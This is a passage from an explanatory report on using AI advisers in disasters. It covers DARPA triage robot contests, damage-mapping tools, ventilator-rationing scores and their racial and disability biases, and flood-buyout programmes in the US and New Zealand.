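
DART won easily overall but came fourth in the dark. A buyer who had seen the systems only in the plane crash would have chosen the wrong one for night work. The machines did become more dependable between the two years. In 2024, six of the 11 teams failed to score on two or more of the three courses, while in 2025 seven of nine scored on both courses. Points can't be converted into the share of casualties that a robot assessed correctly, so they can't be compared with START's figures.

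The scoring also penalized missed bleeds and false alarms equally. A correct report on severe bleeding earned 4 points, and a wrong one lost 2. If a robot estimates a 40% chance of severe bleeding, reporting "absent" earns an average of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.6 points, while reporting "present" earns 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4. A team that wants to win will therefore have its robot report "absent". A medic who thinks a missed bleed is nine times as bad as a false alarm would want the robot to report "present" whenever the chance is above 10%. Before anyone uses software from such a contest in the field, its developers need to reset the threshold for reporting bleeding.

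The final of the DARPA Triage Challenge took place in Texas in November 2026. In the scenario, a tornado had just hit an open-air market, leaving 54 casualties in cars, basements and collapsed buildings, or wandering about asking for help (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*). The robots first took separate tests in finding casualties, rapid triage, assessing injuries and measuring vital signs. They then worked with human medics.

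DARPA gave the $1.5 million grand prize for the second part to RoboScout, a University of Maryland team that used its own drones and three four-legged Spot robots. The runner-up, DART, had won three of the four separate tests, while RoboScout had won only the one on vital signs. The list of winners doesn't include scores, so the margins may have been small. Still, the result suggests that winning most of the separate tests doesn't guarantee that a system will be the most useful to a medic, who has to absorb the reports and act on them.

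DARPA says the grand prize goes to the team that saves the most lives, but the score also measured other things. According to DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for the final, the share of severely injured casualties whom medics treated in time counted for 20%, the speed and accuracy of the machines' own location and triage reports for 50%, and evacuation decisions for 30%. Teams also got 15 bonus points if their machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the time. If the composite score is out of 100, as the component scores are, that bonus is worth as much as raising the share treated in time from 25% to 100%. The score also includes no comparison with medics working alone, so it can't show how many additional lives the robots helped save.

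### Predicting who will need treatment

Entrants in the 2025 algorithm competition tried to predict which trauma patients would need life-saving procedures, first with an expanded health record, then with a basic one, then with only vital signs such as heart rate. The winner, MSAI, scored 25.87, 25.99 and 25.53. Coordinated Robotics, in second place, fell from 26.40 to 24.40. Two other teams scored exactly 16.67 every time, which may be the score for giving every patient the same answer. If so, MSAI's algorithm kept nearly all of its advantage over that baseline when it had only vital signs. This is encouraging for disasters, where responders rarely have anyone's medical history.

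The 2026 final added scarcity. DARPA's *Data Competition* page lists three tasks. Algorithms had to use the first five minutes of care before hospital to predict procedures a patient might need hours later, update those predictions for the next 20 minutes as new data arrived, and scale their recommendations to the resources available. The last task is the right one to set, because which tool is better depends on the number of places. A team called Disruptors won the $1 million prize, but the winners' page again gives no score.

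### Maps of damage

Someone has to decide where to send crews before they can tag casualties. After Venezuela's earthquakes of June 2026, Catholic Relief Services and Caritas Venezuela used a Microsoft system called HASTE to find badly hit areas. Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026), which summarises a Microsoft report from September, adds that HASTE's maps informed decisions within an hour of an earthquake in Colombia in August.

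A HASTE operator labels some damaged and undamaged buildings in satellite or aerial images of the disaster. The system trains a model on those labels and uses it to assess a wider area, and a person reviews the result. Training a new model for each event avoids relying on one trained on different buildings on another continent, but it makes the map depend on a few hurried labels. Microsoft describes the output in its documentation as a preliminary signal that people must check. Images from above also can't show whether anyone is alive under a collapsed roof.

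CLARKE, an AI system from Texas A&M University, uses drone images to grade damage to individual buildings and plan routes around blocked roads. Its developers trained it on images of more than 21,000 homes from 10 disasters. One developer says it produces an assessment in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours. Responders used it after hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026) reports that 125 people from 63 agencies have trained to use it.

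These reports show that both systems are fast and in use, but give no error rates. The same is true of SKAI, a tool from the World Food Programme and Google Research, which the programme says delivers assessments 13 times faster and 77% more cheaply than manual methods. A fast map is useful even with errors, because coordinators would often have no map on the first day without it. But a coordinator needs to know how often a block marked "undamaged" has collapsed buildings in it, since crews will go there last.

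Researchers at North Carolina State University, led by a serving Coast Guard officer, have built a model to rank neighbourhoods without waiting for images. It predicts which census tracts will have the most people needing rescue in the first 48 to 72 hours after a hurricane. According to the university's announcement, *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas* (2026), the model combines census data on people likely to have trouble leaving, such as those with disabilities or little money, with flood risk data from the National Flood Insurance Program. The announcement's description of the tool's purpose is not evidence that crews following its ranking would find more people.

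If the flood data come from insurance policies and claims, the ranking could be wrong for the people it is meant to help, because a poor neighbourhood where few people can afford insurance may look safer than it is. Developers could check this by comparing the model's errors in tracts with many policies and tracts with few.

### Silence from the worst-hit places

Information is often scarcest where the damage is greatest, because phone masts fall and roads close. Suppose 100 people are trapped in one district and 80% of them can phone for help, while 300 are trapped in another where only 10% can. The emergency line gets 80 calls from the first district and 30 from the second. An AI adviser that ranks districts by calls will send rescue boats to the first district, although three times as many people are trapped in the second. Dividing each district's calls by the share of people who can phone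 gives 100 and 300, which ranks the second district first.

That correction needs an estimate of phone coverage, and the estimate may be poor. If a district has lost all coverage, there are no calls to correct. The adviser should then mark the district "no information" in its own colour and recommend sending a drone or a scout. It should do the same for a blank area on a damage map, which may be hidden by cloud. If the software fills the gap with an average or a zero, people looking at the map won't know that data is missing.

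### Tags that go out of date

A triage tag records a casualty's condition at one moment. If one responder spent 30 seconds on each of the 54 casualties in DARPA's final, the round would take 27 minutes, not counting the time spent walking between them. By the end, someone tagged early who had slow internal bleeding could have gone from yellow to red.

The 2025 contest gave teams little reason to reassess casualties. Under its rules, teams were not expected to do so, and they earned points for it only if the robot's first assessment had been correct and the casualty's condition had since changed. They earned nothing when a robot corrected its own mistake, although that correction might matter more to the casualty than any other report.

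An AI adviser is more useful if it shows how old each assessment is and lowers its confidence in that assessment as time passes. It can also suggest whom to reassess first. If 20 places are available, rechecking the casualty ranked third will rarely change who gets one, but rechecking those ranked 15th to 30th often will. People with black or grey tags need a separate rule, because a ranking by urgency alone might never send anyone back to them. The adviser should prompt a responder to reassess them whenever more help becomes available.

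## Advice for rationing intensive care

Responders may send a casualty with a red tag to a hospital that has no free ventilator. The hospital then needs its own rule for choosing among patients, and that rule may govern someone's treatment for weeks. Many US states wrote such rules into their crisis standards of care, which cover how to allocate treatment when a health system can't give everyone the usual care. Most relied on a quick, objective score of organ failure that predicts death fairly well. But when researchers applied New York's rule to patient records, it tended to move ventilators from people with better chances of survival to people with worse ones.

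### From a score to a priority class

The SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) gives 0 to 4 points for each of six systems: lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and brain. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher score means a higher risk of death.

New York's guideline uses the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score to sort patients into colour-coded priority groups. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, give the cut-offs as below 8 for the highest priority (red), 8 to 11 for intermediate (yellow) and 12 or more for the lowest (blue). Blue patients get a ventilator only if one is left over. Patients who get a ventilator have it for a timed trial. Staff recalculate the score after 48 and 120 hours, and a patient who is doing badly can drop to blue and lose the ventilator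 to someone else.

*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Massachusetts combined the SOFA score with patients' long-term prospects. A SOFA score below 6 earned 1 point, 6 to 9 earned 2, 10 to 12 earned 3, and above 12 earned 4. Doctors added 2 points if the patient's other illnesses would probably cause death within five years, or 4 if within one year. Patients with 1 or 2 points had the highest priority, and those with 6 to 8 had the lowest.

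Both rules seem reasonable, but they can rank the same people in opposite ways:

| Patient | New York | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA 6, with an illness likely to kill within a year | Highest | Lowest (2 + 4 = 6 points) |
| SOFA 15, with no long-term illness | Lowest | Intermediate (4 + 0 = 4 points) |

In *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators*, Wunsch, Hill and colleagues (2020) measured this disagreement on 40,439 pre-pandemic admissions of patients who needed a ventilator. They compared New York's rule with a points system by White and Lo that also counts long-term illness. The lowest priority class included 3,612 admissions under New York's rule and 1,738 under the points system, but only 655 under both. With treatment, 39% of the lowest class under New York's rule survived to leave hospital, as did 56% under the points system. Refusing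 ventilators to New York's lowest class would have freed only about a tenth of all ventilator hours.

Part of the disagreement comes from different goals, since White and Lo's system is also designed to save years of life. The score itself is also unstable. When Wunsch and colleagues used each patient's worst measurements from the first day instead of the earliest ones, 60% of the scores changed, and 19% changed by at least two points.

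### The New York simulation

In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) simulated what would have happened if one hospital system had followed the state's rule in spring 2020. Every patient there who needed a ventilator had received one, so the researchers knew who had survived with treatment.

In the simulation, rationing began when more than 250 patients needed ventilators, a threshold equal to 95% of the pre-pandemic supply. This crisis lasted 15 days and involved 674 patients. Each day, the program gave ventilators first to patients in the middle of a timed trial, then to red, yellow and blue patients in that order. It chose at random when a colour had more patients than there were ventilators left, and counted anyone without a ventilator as a death. Because of the random choices, the researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times.

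Under a rule meant to save the most lives, about 164 people on average were refused a ventilator or lost one. In reality, 44.4% of them had survived, compared with 34.8% of the newly intubated patients who received the reallocated machines. The rule therefore worked against its aim by giving ventilators to the group with the lower survival rate.

The initial decision caused few of these losses. Under the rule, about 10 people were refused a ventilator and about 154 had one taken away. Nearly half of these 164 people (45.5%, or about 75) had been on a ventilator for at least a week and had either a middling score of 8 to 11 or a low score that was no longer improving. Of this group, 60.6% (about 45 people) had survived. Among the rest of the 164, about 31% had survived, slightly below the rate for the people who received the machines, so this one group accounts for the whole reversal.

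The rule misclassified these patients because it treated a lack of progress as a sign of failure. Half the patients in the crisis needed a ventilator for more than 12 days, so many who seemed to be making no progress after a week still had time to recover. They had also survived the days in which the sickest patients died. Yet they shared the blue class with people whose organs were failing badly, and the program drew lots among them all.

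Walsh and colleagues tried splitting the blue class into three by current SOFA score, so that the sickest patients lost their ventilators first. Among patients who lost out on a ventilator, the share who would have survived fell from 44.4% to 25.3%. More patients lost out, 188 instead of 164, because the original rule had left some ventilators with patients whose deaths soon freed the machines. Even so, the number of potential survivors who lost out fell from about 73 to 47.

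These results have several weaknesses. The difference between 44.4% and 34.8% is borderline (P = .06), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if the two groups had the same prospects. The data come from one hospital system, and the researchers tested their improved rule on the same patients who had revealed the problem. The comparison also leaves out how long each patient needs a ventilator. Suppose a patient with a 60% chance of survival needs another 14 days, and two new patients, each with a 35% chance, need seven days each. Giving the ventilator to the new patients in turn would save 0.7 lives on average instead of 0.6.

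Missing data are another problem. About half of the daily scores lacked at least one component, often the one for the brain or liver, and the researchers counted each missing component as normal, which is common practice. Of the patients the rule classed as red on the day of intubation, 31% lacked three or more components. Only 20% of these survived, about the same as for blue patients. Some had probably arrived too ill for staff to finish the tests, yet the rule gave them the highest priority.

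### Predicting well overall but misranking a group

A score can be accurate on average and still be unfair to a group. Suppose one of its tests gives everyone in group B two extra points for the same risk of death. If a patient outside the group scores 7, a group B patient with the same risk scores 9, and New York's rule classes the first as red and the second as yellow.

This may not show up in the AUC, which depends only on how the score orders pairs of survivors and non-survivors. Everyone in group B has the same two extra points, so their order doesn't change, and neither does the AUC within the group. If group B makes up 15% of patients, only about a quarter of all such pairs contain one patient from each group, so the overall AUC barely falls. Developers have to compare death rates between the groups among people with the same score.

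Miller and colleagues studied 111,885 US intensive-care admissions from 2014 and 2015. In New York's highest class, 4.0% of Black patients died, compared with 5.1% of White patients, so the score overestimated the risk for Black patients. One likely reason is that the score uses blood creatinine to assess the kidneys, and creatinine tends to be higher in Black patients than in White patients with equally good kidneys. The Black patients were also almost eight years younger on average, but adjusting for age, other illnesses and diagnosis did not remove the gap.

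*The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* (Roy, Showstark and colleagues, 2021) reports that 19% of Black COVID-19 patients at Yale's hospitals had a SOFA score of 6 or more in their first 24 hours, compared with 13% of White patients, but Black patients were no more likely to die. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (Tolchin, Oladele and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the odds of such a score were 1.49 times as high for Black patients after adjusting for age, other illnesses and insurance. The two papers used largely the same patients, so neither independently confirms the other.

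A score that predicts correctly can also give a group lower priority if its members arrive sicker. Riviello and colleagues studied 498 patients whom six Boston-area hospitals had scored in case intensive care resources ran short. The Massachusetts rule put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority class, compared with 8.1% of all others. But the score predicted death about equally well for Black and White patients (AUCs of 0.76 and 0.78). Black patients were much more likely to have COVID-19, and the researchers found no racial difference in priority when they analyzed patients with and without it separately.

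That result rests on only 12 Black patients in the lowest class, about six more than the rate for everyone else would predict, and it barely reached statistical significance (P = .046). In the New York simulation, however, rationing did not appear to increase racial disparities, although the records gave no race for a third of the patients. Riviello and colleagues also cite a study of two Florida hospitals that found no racial difference in priority. Miller and colleagues reply that the Florida study compared only the share of each group placed in each class, and did not test whether people in the same class had the same chance of survival.

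There is fairly good evidence that SOFA somewhat overstates Black patients' risk, at least for the less severely ill. The evidence on how many people would have lost a ventilator as a result is much weaker.

### Correcting the score

Miller and colleagues found that raising the cut-offs by two points for Black patients roughly equalised the odds of death among those who qualified for treatment. By that standard, New York's rule would have wrongly given low priority to 9% of Black patients' admissions in a severe shortage. This correction addresses the error directly, but it sorts patients by race to fix what may largely be a problem with one blood test. It is also based on data from patients treated before COVID-19. Replacing the kidney test with a better one seems preferable. Dropping it would lose information, because the kidney component is one of the more useful predictors of death.

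A lottery would treat everyone alike, but Riviello and colleagues found that it would cost lives without clearly helping any racial group. They simulated shortages among the 244 patients who had been on ventilators:

| Ventilators short | Extra deaths with the score | Extra deaths with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 23 |
| 140 | 76 | 88 |

The score is most useful in a mild shortage, when the hospital only needs to identify the few patients with the worst prospects. In a severe shortage, the hospital has to distinguish between patients with middling prospects, and the score did not clearly do this better than chance (P = .06).

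Other proposals keep the score but compensate for disadvantage. A hospital could reserve some ventilators for people from poorer areas and rank patients only within each group, or use an index of social vulnerability to break ties. These methods can help a group that arrives sicker, which a more accurate score can't do, but they need a good measure of disadvantage. In the Boston hospitals, people from socially vulnerable areas had about the same priority as everyone else, so raising their priority based on address would not have targeted the racial gap. The public process that sets the priorities should decide whether to compensate at all, and developers shouldn't settle it by adjusting a model.

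### Taking a ventilator from one patient for another

A timed trial works only if staff are willing to take a ventilator from someone who still wants it and might live. Doctors often withdraw life support, but usually because it no longer helps the patient or the patient has refused it. In a timed trial, they would withdraw it so that another patient could use it.

Many bioethicists see no intrinsic moral difference between withholding a treatment and withdrawing it. If two patients have the same prospects, arriving two days earlier seems a poor reason to save one and not the other. Reallocation also lets doctors decide with better information. In the New York data, survival was 40% for patients who started as red, 31% for yellow and 22% for blue, and only the difference between red and blue was statistically significant. If a ventilator could never be moved, doctors might refuse to ventilate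 patients with uncertain prospects for fear of tying up a machine.

Opponents reply that a patient already on a ventilator has a relationship with their doctors and depends on the machine to stay alive. Removing it ends that person's life for a benefit to someone else that may never come. People might also avoid hospitals if they thought a sicker or healthier stranger could displace them at any time. The Maryland forums showed that the public shares some of this unease.

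The New York simulation partly supports the opponents of reallocation, because it shows that a crude rule can take ventilators from people who are about to recover. It doesn't show that reallocation is always wrong, because the version with finer classes relied on it just as heavily and did much better. A sensible compromise is to move a ventilator only if the newcomer's chance of survival is clearly higher, for example by at least 20 percentage points, after allowing for how long each person would need the machine. This would save fewer lives on average, but would protect patients from losing treatment over a difference that may be only noise. Doctors should also tell families at the start that the treatment is a trial, and explain what would end it.

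### What disability law allows

Long-term illness and disability often overlap, so rules that count life expectancy raised legal objections early on. According to Wunsch and colleagues, White and Lo revised their points system in April 2020 over concerns that it violated US anti-discrimination law. Massachusetts also stopped scoring lists of illnesses that month and asked doctors to estimate life expectancy instead.

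Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act bars disability discrimination in programmes that receive US federal funds. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services updated its regulations under this law in *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities*. The rule forbids denying treatment because of bias or stereotypes about disability (Disability Scoop, *Feds To Reconsider Rule Barring Disability Discrimination In Healthcare*, 2026). A summary by AAHD (2024), a disability health organisation, lists crisis standards of care among the areas where the department had found discrimination.

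On 23 September 2026, the federal judge in *Texas v. Kennedy* struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on community integration, which concern people's right to receive services outside institutions. DREDF's *National Disability Organizations Condemn the Federal Government's Abandonment of Its Commitment* (2026) states that the rest of the rule is unaffected, so the order left the ban on biased treatment decisions in force. AAPD (2026), another advocacy group, reports that the case is closed. Hospitals should still check for changes, because the department has been reconsidering other parts of the rule and in May postponed the deadline for accessible websites.

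SOFA can disadvantage disabled people. Its brain component uses a coma scale that tests speech and movement, so someone who has never been able to speak may score as sicker than they are, even in their usual health. An AI adviser should compare such patients with their own normal condition.

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in December 2021 that lawmakers must protect disabled people from discrimination if hospitals had to ration care, as Reuters' *German court rules that the disabled must get fair triage treatment* (2021) reported. Parliament responded a year later with a law for shortages caused by infectious disease. According to Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the law let doctors consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and not disability, age or frailty. It required two experienced doctors to agree on each decision and banned taking intensive care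 from one patient to give it to another. It would have made both the Massachusetts points for life expectancy and New York's reallocation illegal.

Doctors challenged the law, and the court declared it void in a decision published in November 2025. The court found that the law interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it, because the matter belongs to Germany's states. The court did not decide whether the criteria or the ban on reallocation were acceptable in themselves. The duty from 2021 remains, and the states may pass similar rules of their own.

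Doctors and disability groups reacted differently to the decision. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the regional medical journal Hessisches Ärzteblatt, welcomed it and argued that no law can settle triage, because each case needs its own judgment. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, feared that protection would now depend on where a person lives. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), Germany's federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree on uniform rules. The law firm Heuking warns that the decision affects doctors' risk of criminal liability, so a German hospital shouldn't assume that the end of the federal ban makes reallocation lawful.

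### What a machine-learned model could improve

A model trained on patient records could avoid several of SOFA's faults. It could give each patient a probability instead of a colour, so the hospital wouldn't have to draw lots among people with very different prospects. It could learn that a missing test is sometimes a bad sign. It could also learn the usual course of a disease, such as that a stable patient on day eight of COVID-19 may be doing well.

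Automating the old score brings few of these benefits. Software at Yale's hospitals calculated SOFA every four hours. When a test result was missing, it used the latest one from the past 72 hours, or assumed a normal value if there was none. Roy and colleagues report that five doctors checked its scores for 50 patients and found a median disagreement of zero. This shows that the software calculated SOFA correctly, but doesn't show that SOFA is a good basis for rationing care.

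Miller and Wunsch used the same public database of admissions from 2014 and 2015, and a model trained on it would have no data on COVID-19. In the first weeks of a new disease, a hospital may have to show very wide uncertainty around the model's predictions and retrain it as patients recover or die. Once rationing starts, the predictions can become self-fulfilling, so rising accuracy wouldn't prove that the model was helping.

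A learned model may also use facts that the law excludes by inferring them from other data. Tolchin and colleagues note that age alone predicts death from COVID-19 lung failure better than SOFA does. A model without access to age could still infer it from kidney function and past diagnoses, and could infer disability in the same way. Developers should therefore check that the model gives the same ranking to disabled and non-disabled patients who had the same short-term chance of survival.

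Writing a rule as software can expose its gaps before it harms anyone. New York's published guideline assigned no triage colour to patients with a SOFA score of exactly 7, so both research teams that programmed it had to choose one. Hospitals should then replay an entire past surge, including every reassessment and ventilator transfer, under both mild and severe shortages. The replay should compare the AI adviser with SOFA, with a lottery and with a policy of letting every patient on a ventilator keep it. If the adviser doesn't outperform that last policy by a clear margin, the hospital shouldn't use it to take anyone's ventilator away.

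## Advice for moving people out of places that cannot be protected

People on an eroding coast or a flooding river can refuse to leave, and they usually have years to decide, whereas a patient in intensive care may have only days to live. Managed retreat is the planned movement of people and buildings away from a hazard. In the United States, this mostly happens through buyouts, in which a public body buys a home at risk, removes the building and keeps the land undeveloped. An AI adviser could help a council decide which homes to buy, when, and on what terms, but it would have to work with rules that exclude some people and give others a reason to wait for disaster.

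### How a buyout works

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is the main funder of US buyouts, and its largest grant programme for them opens only after a federal disaster declaration. A city or county then finds owners willing to sell and applies for the money through its state. The application must cover feasibility, cost-effectiveness and effects on the environment and the community. If FEMA approves, the local government buys the homes, the residents leave, and contractors demolish the buildings or occasionally move them. The land must permanently remain open space. Officials can't force owners to sell.

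*Managed retreat through voluntary buyouts of flood-prone properties* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) analysed 43,633 FEMA-funded buyouts from 1989 to 2017. Local governments ran 94% of them. Counties with buyouts had suffered more flood damage than other counties, but were also richer and more densely populated. Within those counties, buyouts tended to be in ZIP codes with lower incomes and greater racial diversity.

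The difference between counties probably reflects the staff and money it takes to apply for a grant and run a project. The pattern within counties is harder to interpret. Buyouts may be helping poor households escape, or officials may be pressuring them. White residents may also be using buyouts to leave diverse areas. FEMA's records don't identify the owners, so they can't show which explanation is right.

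Economic models predict that rich, crowded coastal communities will build defences and that poor, rural ones will retreat. If so, the communities that most need help to leave are the least able to apply for it.

Buyout projects are also slow and small. The median project took 5.3 years from the disaster to the closing of the grant, although owners may have sold well before that. The median project bought six properties in the first decade of the data and only two in the last decade. Florida, Louisiana and Mississippi were the three states with the most flood damage, but they ranked 23rd, 18th and 21st for buyouts.

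Sociologists at Rice University traced nearly 10,000 households that sold their homes through FEMA buyouts. Most moved only a short drive away, generally to places with lower flood risk. Households in mostly white neighbourhoods tended to accept more flood risk before selling, and usually moved to other mostly white neighbourhoods. Short moves let people keep their jobs, schools and friends. The study covered only people who sold, so it doesn't show what happened to those who refused or never got an offer.

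### What residents want from a move

*Divergent priorities in flood adaptation* (Niemann-Morris, Siders and colleagues, 2025) used 133 studies and reports to compare the stated goals of buyouts with what people reported afterwards. Reducing flood risk made up 63% of the goals, and local governments had set most of them. Half of residents' recorded perceptions instead concerned social and economic results, and another third concerned the buyout process. Across all groups, 79% of the recorded judgments of outcomes were positive, but residents' judgments were largely negative.

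These percentages are rough because one researcher coded all the documents and places with many buyouts had more coverage. Still, an adviser that scores a buyout only by the flood damage it avoids uses the government's measure of success and ignores most of what residents care about.

Hino, Field and Mach compared 27 cases of retreat around the world in a 2017 paper, looking at whether residents wanted to move and whether wider society benefited. Retreat is easiest when both are true. If residents want to move but nobody else benefits, they may not find anyone to pay for the move. If only wider society benefits, the government has to persuade or force residents to leave.

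Even a community that wants to move can be unhappy with how it happens. Isle de Jean Charles, in Louisiana, has lost nearly all its land since the 1950s. Leaders of the tribe that lived there wanted a new settlement where its scattered members could live together again. The federal government granted about $48 million in 2016, and families began moving into new houses some 40 miles inland in 2022. But the state ran the project, and tribal leaders complained that it had sidelined them and abandoned much of their plan.

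Neighbours can also disagree about whether to leave. In Ruidoso, a New Mexico mountain town of 8,000, wildfires in 2024 burned the vegetation that had absorbed rain, and a flood the following July killed three people. The county now hopes to buy about 400 properties. High Country News interviewed two households on opposite banks of the river. The Sextons want to leave, but don't want to sell to another family who would face the same floods. Mike Abraham, whose family has owned his house for 45 years, lives in its two undamaged rooms without heat or running water, and isn't ready to go.

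Abraham worries that a buyout wouldn't pay for another home in the area. A larger payment could solve that problem. But he also pointed to two elk lying in the sun across the river and asked, "What price do you put on that?" This objection may be closer to a taboo trade-off, in which case a larger payment could offend him. An adviser should record each refusal and the reason for it, because the council can act on some reasons and should respect others.

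### Paid to wait for the collapse

On North Carolina's Outer Banks, owners have a reason to wait because federal flood insurance pays only after a house collapses. Suppose an owner has the maximum $250,000 of coverage on a house that will certainly fall within a year. Demolishing it now would forfeit that payment and cost about $36,000, judging by what the Park Service paid in Rodanthe, leaving the owner $286,000 worse off than waiting. One owner told KEYT that moving a house would cost about $55,000 plus the price of a new plot, with no help from flood insurance.

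An adviser that looks for the owner's cheapest option will therefore recommend waiting. Everyone who uses the beach bears the consequences. NPR describes a stranded house in Rodanthe that still contains its couches, refrigerator and steak knives. Waves tore away the stairs years ago, so nobody can easily empty it before it falls.

According to United Policyholders' *Climate peril insurance sand costs no easy fix in Rodanthe*, Congress's Upton-Jones Act, which lasted less than eight years from the late 1980s, paid up to 40% of a policy's value to move a threatened house and up to 110% to demolish it. On a $150,000 policy, that was up to $60,000 for moving and $165,000 for demolition. The rule could make demolition the better deal, even though an owner who moved the house still had it.

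A bill that ABC News described in 2024 would again let insurance pay for moving or demolishing houses before they collapse. In a report from North Carolina's Department of Environmental Quality, a working group also suggests earlier insurance payments and a state programme with its own funds.

An insurer that pays early needs a forecast to avoid paying for houses that would have stood for decades. Suppose it pays $250,000 for each house with a 90% chance of collapsing within two years. One payment in ten will go to a house that would have lasted longer, which adds at most $25,000 to the average cost per house. At a 50% chance, the extra cost could reach $125,000. An AI adviser could estimate these chances, and the insurer and the government could then decide how much to pay to keep debris off the beach.

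### People the rules leave out

Ruidoso's buyouts use money from the US Department of Agriculture instead of FEMA. According to the Village of Ruidoso's *Emergency Watershed Protection (EWP) Buyout Program*, an owner expresses interest, officials check whether the property is eligible, and then an independent appraiser values it as it was before the disaster. The owner can accept the resulting offer, decline it, or withdraw at any time before the sale closes.

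Applicants must be US citizens and have permanent access to the property. The county has sorted more than 1,000 vulnerable properties into five tiers by existing damage and future risk. It plans to focus on the top two tiers, which cover homes that are destroyed or severely damaged. By early May 2026, more than 300 owners had applied, and just over 150 had passed a preliminary check.

Starting with destroyed homes helps people who have nowhere to live. But a family still living in an undamaged house by the river may be in more danger than someone whose home is already gone. An adviser should show damage and future risk separately, so that the county can see when it is choosing between helping the people who lost the most and those most at risk.

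Rosenthal (2026) reports in *Who gets a buyout after rural New Mexico’s flooding?* that many federal buyout programmes exclude mobile-home owners, renters and immigrants. Some of these people lose their homes, and others feel trapped in homes that flood. Someone who owns a mobile home but rents the lot can lose everything and have no land to sell. At a public meeting in March, Ruidoso residents asked what would happen to people from the mobile-home parks.

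An adviser should keep two lists, one of people in danger and one of people who qualify for a buyout. People who are only on the first list need other help, such as a rent deposit, a place in public housing or money for a new mobile home. If the software deletes ineligible applicants at the start, the council won't know how many there are.

### Federal money in late 2026

Federal support for retreat is currently unreliable. In June, Brey's *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear* (2026) reported that communities were scaling back long-planned projects because their grants had been cancelled. In November, SEJ's *Disaster-Prone Communities Face Cuts and Slowdowns in Federal Help* (2026) summarised a report that the Trump administration was cutting or stalling investments in flood and fire protection. CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects* describes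 a queue of major projects awaiting approval.

Some buyouts are still going ahead. FEMA approved money for at least 90 in Vermont in September (Cotton, 2026, *FEMA approves funding for at least 90 buyouts in Vermont*). One of the state's senators said that calling them "long-overdue" was a massive understatement. FEMA approved more in North Carolina in November (Hendersonville Lightning, *FEMA OKs new round of funding to buy and raze homes*).

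Disaster declarations have also become harder to predict. Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026) reports an Associated Press analysis that found slower approvals, with denials falling disproportionately on Democratic-led states. In early December, FEMA refused New Mexico a declaration for October storms that had killed three people and flooded thousands of homes and businesses. Miller (2026), in *‘Clearly, they missed something’*, reports that FEMA's one-page letter gave no explanation except that federal aid was "not warranted". Because FEMA's main buyout grants depend on a declaration, a refusal can also remove one way for people whose homes flooded to move elsewhere.

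Ruidoso has approval for up to $220 million, but the federal share is 75%, so using all of it would require $55 million from other sources. New Mexico has set aside $70 million for a range of recovery work, which could include covering that share. Money can also come from unexpected sources. The Park Service bought two houses in Rodanthe with a fund that gets its income from offshore oil and gas leases (WFAE, 2024).

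An adviser shouldn't assume that a council will receive a grant it has applied for. The adviser should show what happens to each household if the money arrives on time, three years late or never. A family deciding whether to replace a ruined kitchen needs to know that the money may never arrive.

### The Hawke's Bay plan

Three councils in Hawke's Bay, New Zealand, tried to plan for their coast before they were forced to retreat. The sea had already taken several houses, and insurers had withdrawn cover from the most exposed areas. The councils wanted a plan that would last until 2120. They set up two panels of residents, Māori groups, businesses and others, which met in monthly workshops for a year.

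The process combined three methods. In the first, adaptive pathways, the panels began with 18 possible actions, from doing nothing to managed retreat. They combined the practical ones into up to six sequences for each stretch of coast, with steps for the short, medium and long term.

They then used multi-criteria scoring, which rates each plan on several criteria and adds up the points using agreed weights. Technical advisers scored criteria such as how well a plan could respond to an uncertain climate. The panels scored most of the effects on people and the environment, and a Māori group scored the cultural effects. Finally, analysts used real options analysis to estimate each plan's cost and the damage that would still occur, and calculated the cost per point.

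Many residents rejected retreat at the start, but by the end several of the preferred sequences included it as a medium-term or long-term step. The panels agreed on their recommendations in February 2018. All three councils then approved moving to implementation, which they expected to take one or two years.

Researchers who had advised the panels considered the results mixed. Each stretch of coast got one fixed sequence of steps with nominal dates, and the panels left the triggers for later. The flood modelling used only one projection of sea-level rise, to save effort. The scoring also left out cost, which encouraged the panels to assume that engineers could protect the coast for a century. Most of the short-term steps were familiar kinds of protection. Nobody had scored the plans on whether they could get legal permission, so getting it became one of the main obstacles to carrying them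 out.

Ranking plans by cost per point can also mislead, because adding a criterion on which two plans score the same can reverse their order. Suppose one plan costs $5 million and scores 20 points, while another costs $11 million and scores 50. The second is better value, at $220,000 a point compared with $250,000. If a new criterion gives both plans 10 more points, the first costs about $167,000 a point and the second $183,000, so the first now looks better. It is safer to ask whether the second plan's 30 extra points are worth its extra $6 million.

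An AI adviser could easily have tested every sequence against many sea-level projections and warned the panels about errors like this one. But it couldn't have replaced the year of meetings in which residents came to consider retreat.

### Whose losses count for more

Standard cost-benefit analysis, like the score in the Manhattan study, counts every dollar of damage equally. Suppose a council has $100,000, enough to raise one of two houses above flood level, and the household in the other will have to move. Raising the first house would avoid $120,000 of damage for a family that earns $40,000 a year. Raising the second would avoid $300,000 of damage for a family that earns $160,000. By this method, the council should raise the richer family's house, and the poorer family would have to move.

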